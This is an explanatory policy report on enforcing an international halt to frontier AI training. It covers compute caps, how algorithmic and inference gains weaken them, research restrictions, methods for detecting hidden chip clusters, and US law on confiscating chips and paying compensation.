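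Leading developers rarely publish these totals, so comparisons with 2026 models have to rely on trends and hardware. Ord cites an estimate that the computation used for the first stage of training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's in mid-2025 would have grown to 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, though Ord thought that growth had slowed. The hardware would allow a run that large, since 100,000 GB300s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed could complete it in 46 days. A cap set above the computation used for every known model in 2025 may therefore forbid some of the newest ones.

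MIRI deliberately placed its cap well below the leading models, and acknowledges that the figure is a gamble. It compares the search for a safe size to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Scaling laws don't identify a safe size, because nobody can reliably translate the error they predict into abilities such as doing AI research, and because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI also expected any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, during which models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would improve.

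One reader of the post on the discussion site LessWrong predicted resistance because existing laws set much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties from 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models from 10²⁶. But those laws require developers to assess and disclose risks and do not forbid training. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, so MIRI's cap would stop universities and small companies that neither law was written for.

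### Why a fixed limit weakens

A cap restricts the amount of computation, but developers also learn to use computation better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given ability had fallen about threefold a year. A limit that gives the same protection after *t* years must shrink at the same rate:

limit = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ H100s.

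The limit would fall to 5.3 H100s after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. The last is about the speed of one RTX 5090, so governments would then have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and they think it would be wrong to try.

The cap weakens in the same way. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On the threefold trend, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within the MIRI draft's cap by about April 2026.

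Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Regulators would have time to lower the limit during a steady decline, but they might get little warning of a jump that size. Scher and colleagues suspect that large gains remain, because people learn from far less data than AI models do.

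All the proposals allow the limit to be revised. Miotti's 2023 treaty would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could keep an outdated limit in force, perhaps because its own companies had built their business around it.

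### How fast the needed computation falls

The threefold estimate rests on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the first stage of training. MIRI has since reported that newer data show a much faster trend. In December 2025, Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft agreement, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, Scher found the least computation any model had used to reach it so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher combined the results. At the 16-fold rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to one chip after a year.

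Scher called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. It measures how cheaply developers can match an ability that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching a new one. They can copy known methods and train on the answers of stronger models. During a halt, that would help a violator match the best existing models but would help less in surpassing them.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for small models. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure what each contributed, and added estimates from other research. Together, these accounted for a gain of less than a hundredfold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of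 the rest came from improvements that help more as runs get larger, mainly the move to transformers. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a low cap would deny developers much of the benefit. A limit of 16 chips would then have to fall only to about five after three years.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the estimate is for the price of using models, which also depends on chip prices and on how efficiently companies serve their customers. A regulator choosing a rate today would have to plan for anything from 1.5-fold to 60-fold. At the high end, no limit on hardware would remain useful for long.

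### Restricting research as well

MIRI proposes slowing progress itself. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training outside supervised facilities, better AI chips and new ways to manufacture them. A technical body would classify this research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited, which countries could not fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

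Inspectors would supervise training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could use only methods on an approved list and would have to submit their code and data beforehand. A new technique in that code would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors would also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

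One precedent cited for restricting AI research is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person produced it. Courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. Applying such a rule to AI research would be harder because so much of the research is already public, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of the field.

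Opponents think a pause would do more harm than it prevents. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny to an unacceptable level. It also puts the burden of proof on supporters, since societies do not halt most new technologies. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but reply that these restrictions would affect a narrow field and that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more than they would.

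Scher and colleagues have a weaker answer to the problem of detection. Intelligence agencies would probably notice large secret projects, but the paper concedes that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Another commenter on MIRI's post thought that 10²⁰ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in under two hours, might be enough for a superintelligence, and concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing such a limit. If the guess is right, neither the cluster limit nor the supervised facilities would matter much, and the plan would depend on the research ban.

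### Gains from post-training and inference

A cap on training is also based on the assumption that a model's ability depends mainly on the computation used to train it. But developers can improve a trained model by using more computation each time it answers a question (inference), so that it reasons through more steps or tries several solutions. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference.

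Gains from extra inference eventually level off, although developers keep raising the point where this happens. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But if each task takes a hundred times more computation, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. This would slow an economic transformation but would not stop someone who needed only a few answers, for example about making a weapon. Ord still sees a use for caps on training, because models with more training also gain from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable.

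Aguirre's plan deals with the problem by counting inference. Its limit of 10²⁷ FLOP covers all the computation behind a model's answer, including the inference that produces it. Scher and colleagues limit only training, and admit that the growing use of inference is an early sign that their approach may become less effective.

Post-training of older models presents a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues would limit each such run to 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the computation xAI used to post-train Grok 4. Negotiators would have to decide whether several runs on one model count toward a single limit. In 2025, Ord doubted that Grok 4 had gained much from its post-training and suggested that reinforcement learning was extremely inefficient for the largest models. If he is right, a run of 10²³ FLOP would improve a model little unless methods became more efficient.

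Ord describes one such method, which DeepMind used to train AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The program started with an untrained network and searched through thousands of possible moves before each turn, which improved its play. It then trained the network to choose the same moves without the search, and repeated the two steps over 29 million games. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after forty days even the network without search played at a professional level. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory do the same with language models, and thought the process might stall early or work only in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

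This method blurs the distinction between training and inference, which a training cap relies on. The MIRI draft counts repeated self-play as training. But a company could have an existing model write millions of worked solutions, which looks like ordinary inference, and later use them in a small training run. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* closes this gap by also counting the computation that produced the data, and the computation behind that, back to the point where a person made a significant change. An auditor would then have to trace the origin of a vast number of documents.

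### Models that already exist

A halt leaves existing models in place. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty would have banned the possession and use of any system above its cap, including GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because they see no choice. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, and no government can recall the copies. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best commercial ones in December 2026.

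This is acceptable only if existing models are not themselves dangerous. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that current models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is now out of date. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. During a halt, such models could help to find the more efficient algorithms that the research ban is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that human researchers could also study how existing models work and use the findings to invent methods that need less hardware.

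Scher and colleagues propose halting training early, because policing inference is more intrusive than checking for new training and may be impossible. Their power-off rule would work for models in supervised data centres, but anyone could still run a downloaded model on a cluster below the limit.

### Measuring the model instead of the computation

MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but developers can test a model only after training it, when it may be too late. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman nevertheless proposed roughly this kind of limit on 30 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise in steps, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each step.

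Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. The measurement would reflect improvements from more efficient algorithms, which a cap on FLOP would not account for. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop at the agreed value.

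Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, first author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws, published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. MIRI's doubt about scaling laws also applies to perplexity, because it is another way of expressing the average error that those laws predict.

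OpenAI's proposal also depends on companies taking part and reporting their results honestly. Inspectors can't measure the perplexity of a model they don't know exists, and perplexity doesn't determine how many chips a person may own. Governments that wanted to stop hidden projects would still need to limit hardware.

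## Finding the clusters that already exist

A government that has chosen a limit must find the clusters above it. Chipmakers sold millions of AI chips before any rule existed, and no public register lists where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten think this search is the part of a halt most likely to fail as limits get lower. Supervising a chip in a known building is about equally hard at any limit, but a smaller hidden cluster leaves fewer traces and is harder to distinguish from the buildings around it. Two of the eight proposals they compared, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, contain no method for finding undeclared chips.

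### Who owns the chips

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

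Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to judge how much a search could find. They write that the world had 20.2 million AI chips, that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to a named company, and that it had found the buildings housing 15 per cent. These figures are H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the same 20.2 million as H100-equivalents sold through 2025. The percentages are still correct as shares of computing power.

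Epoch AI has since located much more, finding 26 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of March 2026 and 44 per cent, at 86 sites, by September, according to its *AI data centers*. The database's *Methodology* estimates the share for 3 December at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI is a small research group using mostly public sources, and a government could demand documents that it cannot get. But the remaining sites will be harder to find, because the group looks for the largest sites first and many of their owners had announced them.

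About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents had no named owner. Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a group, held 1.1 million of these, and smaller known companies and unknown buyers held the other 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very high, because a million H100s at half speed would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap in any of the proposals, in about 12 days.

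The limit is also uncertain, because a 5 per cent error in the world total would amount to another million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. For most of its estimates, the top of the plausible range is about twice the bottom.

Chips that are not yet running add to the difficulty, because a count of working data centres would miss them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storage or in unfinished buildings.

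### Declarations and sales records

The easiest way to find clusters is to order their owners to report them by a deadline set in law. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under supervision this way. Reports from five companies would cover 71 per cent of computing power. These companies would find it hard to lie on a large scale, because they publish accounts, employ thousands of people who know about the data centres, and buy from suppliers who keep their own records.

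The law would have to specify who must report. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and outside investors or property developers own part of some data centres. Requiring the building's operator to report would avoid most disputes, since every site has an operator, whoever owns the chips.

Declaration can cover clusters of any size, but it depends entirely on owners knowing the rules and reporting honestly. This dependence matters more as the size limit falls. If the 3.4 million H100-equivalents outside the named groups were all in clusters of 16, the limit in the MIRI draft, there would be about 210,000 clusters. Many of their owners would be universities and small firms that had never dealt with a technology regulator.

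The government can check the declarations against sales records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates shows how much an outsider can work out about who owns the chips. Nvidia told investors that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Analysts divide such totals among companies. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI then checks whether the implied spending is plausible given each company's reported investment.

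A regulator could skip most of this inference by demanding invoices, but the invoices would not always name the final owner. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so an investigator would have to trace a chip through the records of at least two companies, and more if the buyer later resold it. Old chips are the hardest to trace, and Epoch AI's estimates begin only in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

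*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that documents from the suppliers of those components could reveal hidden sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares splitting up chip orders to breaking a bank deposit into small amounts to avoid a reporting rule. Banks and investigators already look for split deposits, and the paper suggests that a regulator could audit organisations suspected of splitting chip orders.

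This method needs the cooperation of chipmakers, resellers, suppliers and banks. The United States could compel Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to hand over their records, but only China could compel Huawei. The records become gradually less useful as orders get smaller, because small orders attract less attention and are easier to resell informally. Even with complete records, investigators could know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had identified the owners of 78 per cent of computing power but the location of only 15 per cent.

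### What satellite images reveal

Satellite images can show where a cluster is, and a government can collect them without anyone's permission. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup generators beside the building, and a nearby electrical substation. Analysts usually start with a tip. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large, freshly cleared area, and compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

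Cooling equipment also indicates a site's size, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these it estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. It then converts a site's power into a number of chips:

number of chips = power of the computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networking.

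A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Adding the 14 per cent that Epoch AI allows for other computing equipment gives 1.45 kilowatts per chip, so a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment could hold about 69,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the number would probably be between about 49,000 and 96,000. The estimate is accurate enough to catch an owner who declares only 20,000 chips at such a site, but not one who hides a few thousand.

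The method sometimes fails even at large sites. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooler for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognised as impossible for a building of that size. The group also says it misses many data centres under 100 megawatts, partly because it learns of most sites from news, company announcements and existing databases, none of which would include a hidden cluster.

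A search for hidden sites would instead have to examine ordinary buildings over a wide area. The best public evidence on this comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program that judges whether a building is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below that, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster. These results are the main basis for their conclusion that satellites can detect data centres down to roughly 10 megawatts, which corresponds to about 10,000 H100s.

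They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single study. The result shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but four missed sites are too few to establish the size below which detection fails, and a better program or sharper images might find smaller sites. A national search would also need a very low false-alarm rate, in addition to a high success rate. If the program wrongly flagged even one in a thousand of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, inspectors would have 5,900 false alarms to investigate.

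However, there is a physical reason to expect a drop at around this size. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as other businesses. The table compares three sizes. Most of its entries come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume about 1 kilowatt per chip. The higher power figures use the 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that Parshall (2026) assumes in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

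| | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous power | 10–16 MW | 1–1.6 MW | 100–160 kW |
| Typical cooling | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| US commercial buildings with similar cooling | Few of this size: the site covers only about 2,000 m², and 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² have any cooling tower | 3%, or about 180,000 | 43%, or about 2.5 million |
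| Declared data centres worldwide with at least this much power | 335–1,325 | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 | 10,000–30,000 |
| Other users with a similar steady load | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Smaller businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |

A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and nothing on the outside of the container would reveal what it holds. Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, but they capture only the exterior. Another country can also bar them from its airspace.

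Thermal images could help an inspector check whether a declared site that should be idle is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution heat image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed near-real-time activity in the cooling systems and substations. Thermal images would be less useful for finding small clusters, since many other buildings give off heat. Baker and colleagues also expect underwater data centres and other well-concealed sites to be hard to detect with satellite methods.

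### What electricity records add

A cluster that looks ordinary from outside still uses an unusual amount of electricity, day and night. Utilities can measure how steady this use is with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. It is close to 1 for a cluster that trains continuously, compared with typically about 0.5 for a business that closes in the evening.

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that this helps much with smaller sites. Even a 10-megawatt load is similar to that of a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. They write that a 100-kilowatt cluster would be hard to distinguish from millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

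Parshall's figures suggest that this is too pessimistic. Based on a government survey, Parshall estimates that only 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so even fewer use 100. Very few large buildings have a steady load. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If the same share held for the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, about 3,700 would have a load that steady. A model of the national building stock gives only about eight. The sample was not random, and industrial plants would add to the list, but inspectors could visit a few thousand buildings. A cluster of 100 chips with its own electricity meter would therefore probably stand out, and Parshall argues that even much smaller ones would.

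The owner might instead put the cluster inside a business that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the cluster for the extra load to go unnoticed. On this assumption, fewer than a thousand American sites could hide a cluster of 2,048 H100s, which needs 3.3 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites, such as refineries, steel mills and chemical plants, could hide 20,000 H100s, which need about 32 megawatts. About half of the fifty generate their own electricity, so the local utility's records would not reveal the extra load there. The factor of five is a guess, and more sites would qualify in both cases if it were lower. But the approach narrows a nationwide search for a large cluster to a set of well-documented factories.

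Utilities already search for hidden loads of this kind, mostly to catch thieves, cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 devices to compare the electricity entering each part of the network with the amount its customers' meters recorded. A difference meant that someone was stealing power. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. He reports that BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Malaysia's national utility, TNB, detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025.

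These successes only partly apply to AI clusters, because a company that pays for its electricity leaves no such difference. Investigators would have to rely on the size and pattern of the load. In 2018, the utility in Chelan County, Washington, found unauthorised cryptocurrency miners by looking for sustained jumps in household use. This method can also flag innocent people. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose average use exceeded 3.8 kilowatts, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, sued over the searches. American courts protect homes more strongly than businesses, so a search limited to commercial customers would face fewer legal obstacles.

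China's ban on bitcoin mining was a much larger test. The government, which has authority over local officials and owns almost all of the grid, ordered a crackdown in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where mining takes place from miners' internet addresses, put China's share of world mining at 46 per cent in April 2021 and at zero in July and August. The share was back at about 22 per cent in September and was still about 21 per cent in January 2022. The Centre thought that many miners had never stopped, but had hidden their location for a while by connecting through foreign servers. Because miners can do this, all these figures are uncertain.

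The ban did at least halve China's share, but a fifth of the world's mining remained there even though the government had unusually good access to electricity data. It is unclear from the data whether the government failed to find these miners or failed to act against them. Mining is also easier to scatter than AI training, because each machine can work alone over a slow connection, while the chips in an ordinary training cluster need fast links to one another. But miners have to stay in contact with the outside world, which is how the Centre could count them, whereas a training cluster can run for weeks with little outside traffic.

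Electricity records are least useful against a government. Parshall assumes that investigators can trust the measurements and leaves aside power generated off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a fairly simple way to hide a cluster of any size from this method. A private company would find it harder than a state to conceal large amounts of off-grid power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. They conclude that a state may be able to generate substantial power in secret.

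### Inspection

Images and electricity records identify suspicious buildings, which inspectors then have to enter. Domestic inspections require the owner's consent or a warrant, and Parshall notes that American agencies can obtain administrative warrants for commercial premises. Inspectors need an agreement with the other government to inspect sites abroad. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that, under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each demand inspections of suspected sites or of sites chosen at random.

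An inspector who knows what to look for can recognise a cluster of any size, so the practical limit is the number of buildings to inspect. About 690 sites could host a cluster of 2,048 chips. If one were hidden among them, Parshall calculates that 329 random inspections a year would find it within two years with 95 per cent probability. Those 658 visits would cover nearly every site. Parshall's figures imply that about 21,000 sites could host a cluster of 128 chips. Finding one such cluster with the same probability over two years would take about 10,000 visits a year, a third of the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace-safety agency makes.

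These numbers hold only if inspectors recognise every cluster they visit. If they recognised only half, visiting every possible host once would give only a 50 per cent chance of finding any given hidden cluster. Inspectors would also need to check declared data centres, where an owner might have extra chips. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden rooms while such buildings are under construction. Equipment and documents found at one site may lead inspectors to others, which Rahman regards as a particular strength of inspections.

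How thorough the search needs to be depends on what a violator hopes to gain. In a standard model that Parshall cites, breaking the rules pays only if

probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the gain is as large as the penalty, a 50 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter. A 95 per cent chance deters anyone who values the gain at less than 19 times the penalty. That would probably be enough to deter a company facing prosecution and the loss of its business. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority might value the gain far more, and then even an excellent search would not deter it unless the penalty was also extreme.

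### Informants

A large cluster needs many people to build and maintain it. Parshall estimates that a technician has to work on the hardware about once a year for every 16 chips, or about 625 times a year at a site with 10,000 chips but only about six at a site with 100. Electricians, builders and internet providers may also notice an unusual installation. Any of these people could report the cluster, so finding it this way requires only one insider to cooperate.

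The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers incentives and legal protection. Scher and Thiergart also list spies, accidental leaks and interviews by international officials, and rate such methods as highly feasible. The MIRI draft would also track AI researchers, which could help because the disappearance of several specialists from public life could point to a secret project. Informants are most valuable where other methods are weakest, such as for an underground cluster with its own power supply. Satellites and utility records may not reveal it, but people still have to build and run it. However, a government can select loyal staff and punish anyone who talks, and the owner of a small cluster may need no staff at all.

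Intelligence agencies also have technical tools, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to be of little use in a broad search. The heaviest data traffic in a training run stays inside the building, where outsiders can't intercept it. Sensors can detect vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but investigators must place them near the site, so they can only help confirm an existing suspicion.

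### How large a cluster could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They stress that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment and that intelligence agencies may have abilities the public doesn't know about. Parshall's results are more encouraging for detecting smaller sites, but only in a country whose utilities cooperate.

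Whether this is enough depends on the training cap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach the highest proposed cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, so enforcing that cap could rely largely on satellites, except against anyone hiding a cluster. Even 1,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's much lower cap within two weeks. Enforcing the lower cap would depend much more on declarations, sales and electricity records, and informants, and therefore on governments that want to find the clusters in their own territory. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could quickly exceed either cap.

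The search would be most important at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went straight into a supervised facility, investigators would only have to find the chips sold before the agreement. Hidden clusters could then no longer grow, and their chips would gradually wear out. But as algorithms improved, a cluster too small to matter when the search began could become dangerous.

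## Legal power to take chips, and compensation

Once a government has found a cluster, it needs a law that lets it take the chips or forbid their use, and it may have to pay the owner. In the United States, both the authority required and the duty to pay depend on whether the government takes the property or only regulates it.

### When the government must pay

Governments can take private property for public purposes, a power American lawyers call eminent domain. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it does. The leading case on movable property is the US Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in 2002–03, to keep the market orderly. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the value of the raisins, about $480,000,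 plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court ruled for the family, holding that the government must pay when it takes a car just as it must when it takes a home, whatever the public benefit.

The Court held that the growers' right to any profit the government made from their raisins could affect only the amount of compensation owed. A promise to return confiscated chips after a halt would therefore probably reduce the compensation but not eliminate it. The Court also rejected the argument that growers had given up some raisins in exchange for permission to sell the rest. A government would face the same objection if it made companies surrender some chips as a condition of running the others.

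The government is less likely to owe compensation when it only restricts what owners do with their property. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including objects that traders had acquired lawfully before the ban. It required no compensation, because the owners could still keep the objects or give them away. The closest precedent for switching off a data centre is probably *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). During the Second World War, the government had ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would take more useful jobs. The owners received no compensation, because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

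A restriction can still be severe enough to require payment. Courts consider the owner's economic loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. The length of a halt would matter. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But land can still be built on after a freeze ends, whereas AI developers typically stop using a leading chip for their most advanced models about four years after its release. The chips would therefore lose most of their value during a halt of several years.

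The law is least settled on bans on possession, as shown by a long dispute over bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In 2018 the government classified them as illegal machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. A federal appeals court denied compensation because the law on machine guns already limited ownership, according to Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021). In 2024 the Supreme Court found that the agency that issued the rule had never had the authority to do so, and owners revived their claims.

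The government then argued that it had not physically seized anything. The US Court of Federal Claims rejected this, ruling that a formal demand backed by criminal penalties was enough (quoted by the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation, 2025). In June 2026 the court let claims proceed over 85,000 bump stocks, the cost of destroying them, and a manufacturer's lost patent rights (Inverse Condemnation, 2026). The owners have not yet won, and another federal court has held that a state ban on bump stocks was not a taking.

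Owners of AI chips would have a stronger case than the bump-stock owners had in 2021, since no earlier American law limited who could own an H100. Confiscation would almost certainly require payment, and an order to destroy chips probably would too. A ban on large training runs probably would not, because owners could still use their chips for other work. It is less clear whether compulsory placement in supervised facilities would require payment, because the company would keep its title and much of its income but would lose possession if someone else ran the facility. A government could reduce the risk of owing compensation by letting companies keep chips in their own buildings under a licence that requires inspections.

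### What a president could do alone

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) would constrain a president who wanted to seize chips quickly. Harry Truman had ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress, which had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Offering to pay for the chips would not remove the need for that authority, because eminent domain also requires a statute.

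The table compares the powers a government might try to use.

| Power | Could it take chips? | Could it restrict them? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent domain | Yes, with payment | Not its purpose | Congress must authorise the taking and provide the money |
| Defense Production Act | No | It can direct sales and require reports | Congress wrote it to secure supplies |
| Emergency economic powers | Only some foreign property, during hostilities or after an attack | It can freeze property in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
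| Export controls | No | It can restrict exports and some uses abroad | Most domestic use is out of reach |
| A new statute | Yes, with payment | Yes | Congress has not passed one |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 2023 President Biden used one of the remaining powers to make companies report large training runs. The act also lets the president put defence orders ahead of private contracts, allocate materials, and forbid the hoarding of anything designated as scarce. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that advanced GPUs might qualify as scarce. On a generous reading of the act, the president could also make cloud companies refuse customers the government had not vetted.

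But the act exists to increase the supply of things the country needs for its defence, while a halt would withhold them. Mark and Scher conclude that the risk of losing in court is too high to rely on the act, although nobody had challenged Biden's order before President Trump revoked it. They expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so confiscating the industry's main equipment would surely count as such a matter.

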